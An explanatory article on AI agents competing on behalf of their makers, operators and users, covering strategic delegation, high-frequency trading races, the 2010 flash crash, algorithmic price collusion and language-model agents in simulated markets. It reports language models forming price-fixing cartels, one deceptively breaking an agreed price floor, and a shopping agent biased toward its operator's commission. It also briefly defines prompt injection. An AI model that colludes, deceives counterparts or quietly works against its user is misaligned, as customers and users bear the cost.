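# AI agents that compete for their makers, owners and users: from market software to physical robots

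## What it means for a machine to compete for someone

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each step. Such programs trade shares, set prices against rival sellers and haggle with one another over goods. A robot is an agent that acts through a physical body. Driverless cars are robots in this sense, including robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. Agents compete when the people or firms behind them want things that they cannot all have, such as the last share at a good price, a customer or a gap in the traffic.

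Long before computers, lawyers and economists used "agent" to mean a person who acts on someone else's behalf, such as an estate agent or a company's manager. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for. It is usually clear who the principal is when the agent is human, but often unclear when the agent is a machine, because its maker, owner and user may be different parties, each with a claim on what it does.

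### Creator, operator and user

The creator is the firm that builds the agent and sets its goals. The operator runs the agent, or a fleet of them, day to day. The user is the person the agent serves directly, such as a shopper or a passenger. One firm may be both creator and operator, as when a company designs and runs its own robotaxis.

Each party can shape how the agent behaves. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how this works for agents that run on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The developer first trains a model to predict text, then adjusts it so that its outputs score well with human raters or fit a set of written principles. The agent later receives the user's request along with further instructions that the user generally cannot see. An outsider may also try to influence the agent by prompt injection, which means placing text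 in its input to make it follow someone else's instructions.

Suppose an AI laboratory has built a model, a retail website runs a shopping assistant on it, and a shopper asks the assistant for running shoes. If it quickly finds a good pair at a fair price, the shopper is content, the website makes a sale and the laboratory earns its fee, so their interests align. Now suppose two marketplaces stock the same shoes, and the more expensive one pays the website a commission. The shopper is better off buying from the cheaper marketplace, but the website is better off if the shopper buys from the other, and the shopper may never learn that there was a choice. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of shopping agents with a systematic bias toward certain marketplaces. They add that scattered mistakes by many small buyers would roughly cancel out, but mistakes in the same direction could make prices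 a worse reflection of what people want.

An agent may also affect bystanders, people who are not its makers, owners or users. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can pick one later and cancel the rest. The assistant serves its user well, but other diners find every restaurant full.

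### Why an owner might give an agent a different goal

A principal can sometimes do better by giving an agent a goal that differs from the principal's own, provided the other side knows about it. The economist Thomas Schelling showed why in Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, with the example of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. A buyer who is free to pay $20,000 may well end up paying close to that. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows all this, the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the agent gets a lower price because it cannot offer more.

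Schelling also described an agent with motives of its own. A private motorist who threatens to sue after an accident is not very convincing, since a lawsuit is more trouble than it is worth. People believe the same threat from an insurance company, because it has a reputation to keep up for the next accident. Schelling (1980), in a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, grouped handing a threat over to such an agent with intimidating another driver by going too fast to stop in time. The encounter between the drivers is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield and both lose heavily if neither does.

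Strategic delegation means giving an agent goals different from one's own because rivals will react to the agent's goals. A market with two sellers provides a numerical example.

Two firms make the same product at no cost, and each chooses how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output. An owner who expects the rival to produce *r* units earns most by producing (12 − *r*)/2. If both owners reason this way, they settle at 4 units each, since (12 − 4)/2 = 4. The price is then 4, and each earns 16.

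Now the owner of firm A has an agent choose the firm's output and tells it to maximise profit plus a bonus of *s* for every unit sold. The agent's best output is (12 + *s* − *r*)/2, which is more than the owner would have chosen. Firm B's owner knows about the bonus, expects A to produce more, and cuts back. Solving for both outputs together gives 4 + 2*s*/3 for A and 4 − *s*/3 for B, at a price of 4 − *s*/3. A's profit, which is the price times A's output, is highest at *s* = 3. Firm A then produces 6 and earns 18, while B produces 3 and earns 9.

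A's owner could not have achieved this by announcing an output of 6, because B's owner can work out that an owner who cares only about profit does best with 4.5 against a rival who makes 3. The agent, however, will produce 6, because its instructions make 6 the best choice. If the agent is a program, the bonus is a number in its objective and costs the owner nothing.

B's owner can do the same. Each owner's best bonus is now (12 − the rival's bonus)/4, so in equilibrium both set a bonus of 2.4. Both firms produce 4.8, the price falls to 2.4 and each earns 11.52. Neither owner gains by dropping the bonus alone, because that owner's profit would fall to 10.24.

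| | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both owners decide for themselves | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| Only A uses an agent with a bonus | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 |
| Both use agents with a bonus | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 | 46.08 |

The last column is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. The owners together lose 8.96 and the customers gain 14.08 between the top row and the bottom row.

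John Vickers studied the case of a single delegating firm in 1985. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) worked out the general theory for owners who all hire managers and can reward them for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. (With no production costs, revenue and profit are the same, which is why the example uses a bonus per unit.) They concluded that owners who care only about profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise it, as long as the managers know one another's incentives.

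A manager's bonus can't influence rivals who don't know about it, so each owner has a reason to make it public, although Fershtman and Judd expected managers to discover one another's true incentives in time anyway. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, and in their model the distortion fades as the number of firms grows, so strategic delegation applies to markets with a few large competitors.

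Fershtman and Judd raised a reasonable objection to their own result, which is that if both owners end up poorer, they could just order their agents to produce 4 units. They probably would if conditions never changed. But an owner hires an agent largely because conditions do change and the agent sees the changes first, and a fixed order would waste that advantage. An agent that is free to react can also be influenced by the incentives a rival owner chooses.

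### Who else gains or loses

In the example, the customers benefited from the owners' decisions to delegate, although they took no part in those decisions and neither owner considered them. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a decision and that the decision-maker therefore does not consider. In other cases, the effect on customers could be a cost.

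Fershtman and Judd also looked at firms that sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. A firm that expects its rival to produce more will cut its own output, but a firm that expects its rival to charge more will raise its own price. Each owner therefore prefers an agent that is slow to cut prices, because the rival will then charge more too. When both owners instruct their agents this way, prices rise above the level that profit-seeking owners would have set themselves, and both firms earn more at their customers' expense. The owners' motive and method are the same as before, but whether customers gain or lose depends on how the firms compete, which customers do not choose.

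People on the pavement when two delivery robots meet cannot opt out the way a customer can decline to buy. They may lose time or be injured, rather than lose money.

### Do models built for people fit machines?

Schelling, Fershtman and Judd were writing about human agents. Hadfield and Koh ask how far such economic models apply to AI, and answer cautiously. An obvious argument for applying them is that engineers build AI systems to achieve objectives with the actions and information available, which is roughly how textbooks describe an economic agent. In several experiments, language models have also made the choices that the standard theory of rational choice predicts.

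Hadfield and Koh contrast this with other experiments that cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences at all. In a 2024 test of economic reasoning in strategic settings, the best model scored only 33% better than guessing. Much stronger models have since replaced those, and Hadfield and Koh warned that findings about one generation may not hold for the next. Their other concern is less outdated. A developer can specify a reward and still not know what the finished system is pursuing, because nobody can yet identify a goal from the billions of numbers inside a neural network. They also point out that small differences between people and machines can grow large once many agents react to one another.

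Strategic delegation needs an owner who can choose the agent's goal, an agent that acts on that goal, and a rival who can see it. Choosing the goal should be easier with software, because a firm has limited control over what its human managers want, whereas a designer can in principle write any reward. Hadfield and Koh sketch a "preference selection game" in which people first pick their agents' goals and the agents then bargain. Since a principal often does better with an agent that is less desperate for a deal, each side is tempted to pick a more stubborn one. They warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. In Schelling's house example, if the seller has made a commitment to $19,000 that is as binding as the buyer's, no sale takes place, although both sides would have preferred a deal.

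Programs might read each other's source code before they act, and Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which this lets two programs cooperate where ordinary players would betray each other. But if an agent is built on a neural network, even someone who has its code may not be able to tell what its goal is. Hammond and colleagues also point to a proof that, in some cases, telling agents to pursue objectives other than their principals' real ones leaves every principal at least as well off. I therefore think the duopoly shows what owners have reason to try, but is a much weaker guide to what their machines will do.

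### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues usefully sort failures involving several agents by how the agents' goals were related and whether anyone wanted them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure between agents whose goals are compatible. Two driverless cars on the same road have nearly compatible goals, since a collision would harm each far more than edging ahead would help it. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The test involved no real cars, but it shows failures caused by a mismatch between two rules that are each sensible.

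Conflict is a failure between agents whose goals are at least partly opposed. Hammond and colleagues count any outcome as conflict if an available alternative would have made some agent better off and none worse off. No such alternative exists when goals are completely opposed, because every gain is someone's loss. They cite a test in which 15 language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

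Collusion is cooperation where the rest of us want competition. It includes tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without any agreement. In the duopoly, two owners who held their output to 3 units each would sell at a price of 6 and earn 18 apiece, at the customers' expense. Which label fits depends on whose interests are counted. For the two owners alone, the fall in each owner's earnings from 16 to 11.52 is conflict, since both would gladly go back. If the customers are counted too, it looks like a market working properly, because they would lose by going back.

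Plain malfunction is different again. A robot that hits another because its camera missed an obstacle has failed at its own goal. Hammond and colleagues also treat incompetence and vulnerability separately from these three failures. A rough test is whether the incident would still have happened if one firm had owned both machines. If so, rivalry did not cause it, even if it looked like a fight.

The first cases cover software, where the stakes are mostly money. They include trading programs on stock exchanges, pricing and bidding programs, Claude agents that bargained for employees of the AI company Anthropic, and agents that manipulate or shut out their rivals. The later cases cover physical robots, including three rival robotaxis in Austin, the question of how assertively a driverless car should drive for its passenger, robotaxis that get in the way of ambulances and fire engines, and delivery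 and household robots. Competition is easiest to recognise in the software cases. The robot cases also involve bystanders who never agreed to deal with any of the firms, and several are included because they look like rivalry but may not be.

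## Trading programs racing each other on stock exchanges

Computers now handle most trading in shares, futures and currencies, a job that people on trading floors still did in the 1990s. Many shares trade in several places at once, and trading firms run programs that make money when prices briefly differ between them. Such a firm often writes its own programs and trades with its own money, so the agent's creator, operator and principal are the same party, and there is little doubt about whom it serves.

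### How a race works

A market maker is a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker on exchange B offers to sell a share for £10.02. News arrives and the price on exchange A jumps to £10.05. The offer on B is now out of date, and whoever accepts it gains about 3p a share at the market maker's expense. The race then runs as follows:

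1. Programs at several firms receive the new price from exchange A at almost the same moment.
2. Each program sends exchange B an order to buy at £10.02.
3. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer.
4. Exchange B deals with the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order is first, that firm gets the shares and everyone else is too late. If the cancellation is first, nobody gets them.

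Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency means delay. One firm profits even though it knows nothing the others don't. In 2015, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim showed that the exchange's own rules cause this. The exchange treats time as continuous and processes orders one at a time, so even a tiny lead decides who trades.

Being fast only partly protects a market maker. If it races four equally fast firms, it will on average cancel its quote in time in one race out of five and lose money in the other four. It has to recover those losses from its other customers through a wider spread. For example, if it loses 1.8p to a rival in a race for every nine ordinary trades of the same size, it must earn an extra 0.2p on each of the nine.

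Firms therefore spend heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchange's computers. A firm that buys a faster link wins more races until its rivals buy one too. Each firm then wins as often as it did before, but all of them have paid for the link. This is conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, because every firm would be better off if none of them had spent the money. Customers help to pay for this rivalry, whereas they gained from the one between the two delegating owners in the duopoly.

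### How often races happen and what they cost

Races are hard to find in ordinary market data, which record completed trades and standing offers but not failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used messages from the London Stock Exchange's systems, including replies to firms whose attempts came too late. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator where two of the researchers worked, used its legal powers to get the data. They contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest listed British companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. A single clock stamped each message as it reached the edge of the exchange's system, after which a firm could not speed it up.

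Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race if at least two participants sent competing messages about the same share and price at nearly the same time, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. Two desks at the same firm could meet this definition, so the researchers also ran the analysis counting only races between different firms.

A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly after the first loser's, because of small random delays inside the exchange. Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses. Such concentration might raise worries about tacit collusion in a market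 where firms set prices more slowly.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money if the shares were valued one second later. But Aquilina and colleagues estimated that together, races cost other investors 0.0053% of what they trade, or about 53p on a £10,000 trade. Since the average spread was just over 0.03%, they calculated that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper.

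Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total cost of these races at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how they defined a race. It is much less certain than the British one because it assumes that nine weeks on one exchange represent other countries and years. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races take place. They concluded that ordinary households need not worry about this cost when saving for retirement, but that it matters to large investors.

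### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Unlike these costs, the flash crash was neither small nor predictable. US share prices had already dropped by about 4% that day when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures, published their explanation in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch (2010) printed an edited version of the summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*.

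The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) electronic platform, and one contract was then worth about $50,000. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. New York time, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

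At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had used people and several programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

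High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought some of the first contracts. They soon had about 3,300 more than they had sold, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. They were also trading so much with each other and everyone else that volume rose, and the mutual fund's program sold faster in response. With a 9% target, the program sells 900 contracts in the minute after 10,000 change hands. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, even if no new buyer has appeared.

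In the 14 seconds between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. The E-mini fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and the standing offers to buy it shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 CME's system automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, explained that the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second and that the gap between the best offers to buy and sell had briefly widened to 6.5 points. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

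Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, and now had to decide whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to continue trading. Some offered worse prices, and others left the market altogether. Orders to sell at any available price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that market makers leave far from the real price because the rules require them to quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The staff counted more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many came from ordinary investors, including some who had left instructions to sell automatically if a share fell to a certain price.

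### Did the fast traders cause it?

According to the SEC and CFTC staff, the large sale set off the crash and the reactions of other programs made it worse. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested the role of the fast traders using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They identified high-frequency traders and slower market makers from each account's behaviour in the three days before the crash, so that unusual behaviour on the day itself would not affect the sorting.

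They then compared, second by second, how much each group bought or sold as prices moved. When prices collapsed, this pattern stayed the same for the high-frequency traders but changed for the slower market makers. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In an earlier draft from 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

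The fast traders could have deepened the fall even though they behaved normally. Their habit of quickly selling what they have just bought does little harm when there are many other buyers, but it can push the price down when there are few. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on ordinary days these traders tended to buy just before prices rose, as one would expect of firms that win latency races. A traditional market maker does roughly the opposite and buys as prices fall. The trading records can't show how far the E-mini would have fallen without the fast traders.

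There are also reasons to doubt that the large sale explains everything. By 2:45 the mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and it sold the rest by about 2:51, while the price was rising. The program therefore put the same selling pressure on the market during both the fall and the recovery, and the difference was whether anyone else wanted to buy. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program had never sent orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half its orders were of that kind, which makes Nanex's objection hard to defend. The 2017 paper is not a fully independent check on the official account, because the staff had drawn on its first version.

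The crash seems to have been caused partly by rivalry and partly by bad design. A single firm that owned all the programs would have had no reason to sell the same contracts to itself thousands of times, so the hot-potato trading depended on rivalry. The mutual fund's program, however, was following a badly chosen instruction from the fund rather than competing, and it might have pushed the price down no matter who owned the programs on the other side.

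### Halts and cancelled trades

A five-second halt is very long for programs that win races by 10 millionths of a second. During CME's pause, traders could send, change or withdraw orders, but none could trade. The exchange then matched the waiting orders in a single auction, as it does at the start of each day, and resumed normal trading. Buyers had time to come back, and being slightly faster no longer decided who traded.

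The market makers' own pauses had the opposite effect. One firm that stops trading protects itself and does little harm, but when many stop separately, the remaining sellers have nobody to sell to. A halt for everyone stops the sellers too. Such a halt is easier to impose on the E-mini, which trades in one place, than on a share that trades on many exchanges, because a halt on one exchange can send orders to the others. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses and the same price limits in all US stock markets, although it had an interest in presenting its own system as the model.

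Within weeks, the SEC began a trial of a "circuit breaker", a rule that halts trading automatically after a large price move. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped on all US markets for five minutes. The trial covered the S&P 500 companies from June 2010 and about a thousand large companies from September. The older market-wide circuit breakers had not been triggered on 6 May. The staff also considered limits that would block trades at extreme prices but let others continue, and US exchanges later adopted such limits.

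After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges also agreed to undo some of the damage by cancelling trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. If a share had been trading at $40 before 2:40, they cancelled a sale at $16 and the seller got the shares back, but a sale at $17 stood.

Cancelling trades can hurt people too. Suppose a firm buys a share during the crash and immediately sells it elsewhere. If only the purchase is cancelled, the firm has sold a share it no longer owns. Several firms told the staff that uncertainty about cancellations had made them less willing to trade that afternoon, when buyers were most needed. In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules for deciding which trades to cancel.

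### Would auctions end the races?

Frequent batch auctions would address ordinary latency races, which halts do not. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price instead of handling them one by one. In the earlier example, the market maker's cancellation would count even if it arrived slightly after the buy orders. If the market maker failed to cancel in time, the firms that wanted the shares would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise towards £10.05.

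If auctions ran every tenth of a second, a lead of 10 millionths of a second would help only when news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, or about one time in 10,000. Firms would then have much less reason to pay for faster links.

The high-frequency trading industry disputes that there is much of a problem. Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for it, said in 2016 that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth." The London data show that the practice is common, but its small cost per trade gives the industry a better argument that a redesign is not worth the trouble. Electronic trading has also made markets much cheaper for investors, though Aquilina and colleagues note that most of that improvement seems to have come by the mid-2000s and that batch auctions would keep the useful parts of electronic trading. An exchange that switched to auctions alone might also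 lose customers to exchanges where they could trade immediately.

Budish helped develop the auction proposal and measure the problem it is meant to solve, so he is not a neutral judge. The firms that win races, and the businesses that sell them speed, have a financial interest in opposing it. Regulators have ruled on several proposals to slow fast traders down slightly, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on what to do.

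Auctions would have changed how quickly the other programs could react to the main problem on 6 May, a very large seller and too few buyers, but they would not have removed it.

### Why exchanges can stop and reverse trades

All of these remedies depend on the exchange's position between the competing programs. Every order passes through its computers, so it can stop all the programs from trading there without any firm's cooperation. Stopping is also fairly safe, because an unfilled order can wait, whereas a robot that halts in traffic may block an ambulance. The exchange can also cancel a trade and return the money and shares, at least if it acts before too many other deals depend on that trade.

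The exchange also records which account sent each order, although traders cannot see one another's identities. Investigators used these records to identify the large sale and follow contracts from one firm to the next. The records do not include the programs' instructions, so SEC and CFTC staff had to interview trading firms to learn why many had withdrawn. They published their full findings almost five months after the crash, which had lasted less than half an hour.

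## Pricing and bidding programs: price wars and high prices without an agreement

Many petrol stations and online shops use programs to set their prices, and they don't sell through a shared exchange that could halt all of these programs at once. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015.

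If rival programs compete too little, customers pay more. If agents compete too hard, their own principals lose money.

### How programs learn to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms that sold similar products. Each firm had a program that repeatedly chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the price a monopolist would charge. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. The programs could not communicate, started with no information about demand, and had no instruction to collude. Each program's goal was its own firm's profit, not a special goal set by its owner as in strategic delegation.

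The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A program keeps a table with one row for every pair of prices that the two firms might have charged in the previous period, and one column for each price it could charge next. With 15 prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the profit, now and later, that will follow from charging that price in that situation. In every period:

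1. The program finds the row for the last pair of prices and usually charges the price with the highest entry. Sometimes it charges a random price instead, which happens less and less often.
2. It records its profit and the rival's price.
3. It updates the entry it used: new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next row).

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Because future profit counts, a price cut that earns a good profit today can still get a low entry if it leads to a row where profits are poor.

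Calvano and colleagues measured the firms' profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what a monopolist that owned both firms would earn. The average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have learned badly. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut first ended up worse off.

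The demand formula in the experiment shows why undercutting a rival can lose a firm money. Suppose each unit costs 1 to make and there are 100 potential customers. Each firm earns 22.3 at the competitive price of about 1.47 and 33.7 at the monopoly price of about 1.92. If both charge 1.78, each earns 32.3, which captures nearly 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 earns 35.5 for one period. The rival then typically drops its price to about 1.54, and if the first firm charges about the same, both earn only about 25. The price cut has gained the firm 3.2 once and lost it more than 7 in the next period alone.

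The high prices largely disappeared when this kind of punishment could not work. When profit in the next period was worth only 35% as much as profit today, the gain fell to 16%. This is good evidence that the programs had learned something close to tacit collusion, which for economists involves rewards and punishments as well as high prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. A government database makes every station's prices public, so the software can track rivals' prices closely.

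The researchers had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often each station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and local weather. If at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the software's release (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers).

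Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For example, a station that expects a good year might be more willing to invest. Assad and colleagues therefore estimated the software's effect from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it, rather than from each station's own decision. They took this share as a sign that the brand's headquarters was encouraging adoption.

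According to Clark and Ershov, adopting the software raised margins by about 15%, so a station with a margin of 10 cents a litre would now earn 11.5 cents. The published study found an increase only at stations with local competitors. If the software had mainly helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors would probably have benefited too.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software, and they were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. After adoption, stations in these markets became no more likely to follow a competitor's price increase, but more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut of their own, which resembles the punishments in the simulation.

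The study only infers which stations used the software, and it cannot establish whether neighbouring stations bought it from the same supplier. If they did, the supplier might have coordinated their prices, which is a different problem from separate programs learning to avoid competition. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

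### Language models as sellers

Both of these studies concern older kinds of software. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran a similar two-firm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 choosing the prices. In each of 300 periods, the model received its costs, recent prices and sales, and the plans it had written in the previous period. It was instructed to put long-run profit first. The instructions did not mention collusion, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

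Prices settled above the competitive level, and a small change in the wording of the model's instructions affected how far above. Prices were higher when the instructions included a line against actions that undermine profitability than when they included a line explaining that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. With the first version, profits were close to those of a monopoly.

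Fish and colleagues then tested whether the model's written plans affected its prices. They returned to early periods of the experiment, replaced the plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set prices again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. These effects are fairly small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so plans to avoid price wars probably explain only part of the result.

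Some runs also ended with prices above the monopoly level, which doesn't benefit either firm. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any case where learning programs reach prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. This definition is broader than Calvano's, and some of what it covers may just be bad pricing.

In an August 2026 revision, the researchers report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, which is newer and much more capable than GPT-4. Language models may also find other ways to avoid competing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models, without communicating directly, divided several products between them so that each specialised.

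### Long training, few sellers and simple markets

Laboratory markets are much simpler than real ones, and Q-learning is slow. With mid-range settings, Calvano's programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that is about eight years, and a firm using such a program would be charging random prices much of that time.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs finish learning, and that firms could train them in a simulation first. But such training only partly carries over to new conditions. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that could still mean months in a real shop. Language models are a better answer to this objection, because they come already trained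 and reached high prices within 300 periods.

The number of sellers matters more. In Calvano's experiment, the gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. It also fell when demand varied randomly, and dropped below 60% when a competitor kept entering and leaving the market. The researchers mostly tested these complications one at a time, so the results don't show what would happen in a market with many sellers and several complications at once.

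The petrol stations show that the effect also occurs outside simulations, but the clearest evidence there also comes from places with two or three competitors. Tacit collusion by software therefore seems most likely where a few sellers compete repeatedly and can see each other's prices.

### A cartel of vending machines

Fish and colleagues let the models communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, several language models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email each other, trade and send each other money, and Andon Labs judges them only by how much money they have at the end.

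In February 2026, Futurism reported on a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got three rival models to fix prices at $2.50 and $3.00.

A run in July involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They all paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and, when the others agreed, immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and made it the cheapest seller.

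TechFeed reported that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) ranks Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that figure appears to be Opus 5's average from a separate test in which each model ran a machine without competitors.

The agreement over email was an ordinary cartel rather than tacit collusion. In Calvano's experiment, the rival's response made a sudden price cut unprofitable, but Sol broke the email agreement and still won. Customers gained little at first because the price had fallen by only a cent.

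Some model releases collude more readily than others. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, colluded less than earlier models. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, an Andon Labs post, attributes this to fear of the consequences rather than to ethics. In one case the model rejected collusion as "risky and probably against the rules." The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. These results are a poor guide to how often a model would collude in a real business, because it may behave differently if it believes no real people are affected.

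### When agents bid too low

Undercutting can also become routine. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a freelance website, AI-Work, where language models competed for small jobs. In each round, an agent either trained a skill or bid by ranking the jobs it wanted and naming a price for each. It could see the jobs' budgets and some of its rivals' reputations, but not their bids. An agent's reputation for a job depended on its past work of the same type, with recent work counting most.

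The website scored each bid as reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ price)^0.4 and added some random variation before it assigned the jobs. Before that variation, an agent with a reputation of 0.6 would have to ask for only 52% of the budget to match the score of an agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asked for 80%.

Publishing the previous round's winning prices lowered pay. In the later rounds of these simulations, the average winning bid was 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret. That is about 14% less pay for the same job. Pay fell under every variation of the rules that the researchers tried. Agents also trained less on average, though this result depended more on the details of the simulation.

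Pay also fell when the website gave more weight to price and less to reputation. As the weight on price rose from 0.1 to 0.9, agents told to reason about their skills, rivals and long-term plans cut their average bids from 93% to 62% of the budget.

An agent can gain by bidding low even if the agents lose as a group. In a comparison of eight language models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average winning bid, at 55% of the budget, but it won so many jobs that it also earned the most. If every agent did the same, they would divide the same work for less money, and clients would pay less, as customers did in the duopoly.

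Clients can also lose if low-priced agents neglect their skills. When Chiu and colleagues linked pay to the quality of the work, agents trained more, and the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale.

Public prices seem to have helped German petrol stations avoid competing, but in AI-Work they made competition harsher. This is probably because a petrol station faces the same few neighbours every day and can match a price cut before it loses many customers, whereas an agent has many rivals to watch and cannot win back a job it loses to a lower bid. AI-Work also leaves out the cost of running the agents. Real owners would have to pay for computing, which should stop them from bidding very low for long but also means a price war could leave them with a loss.

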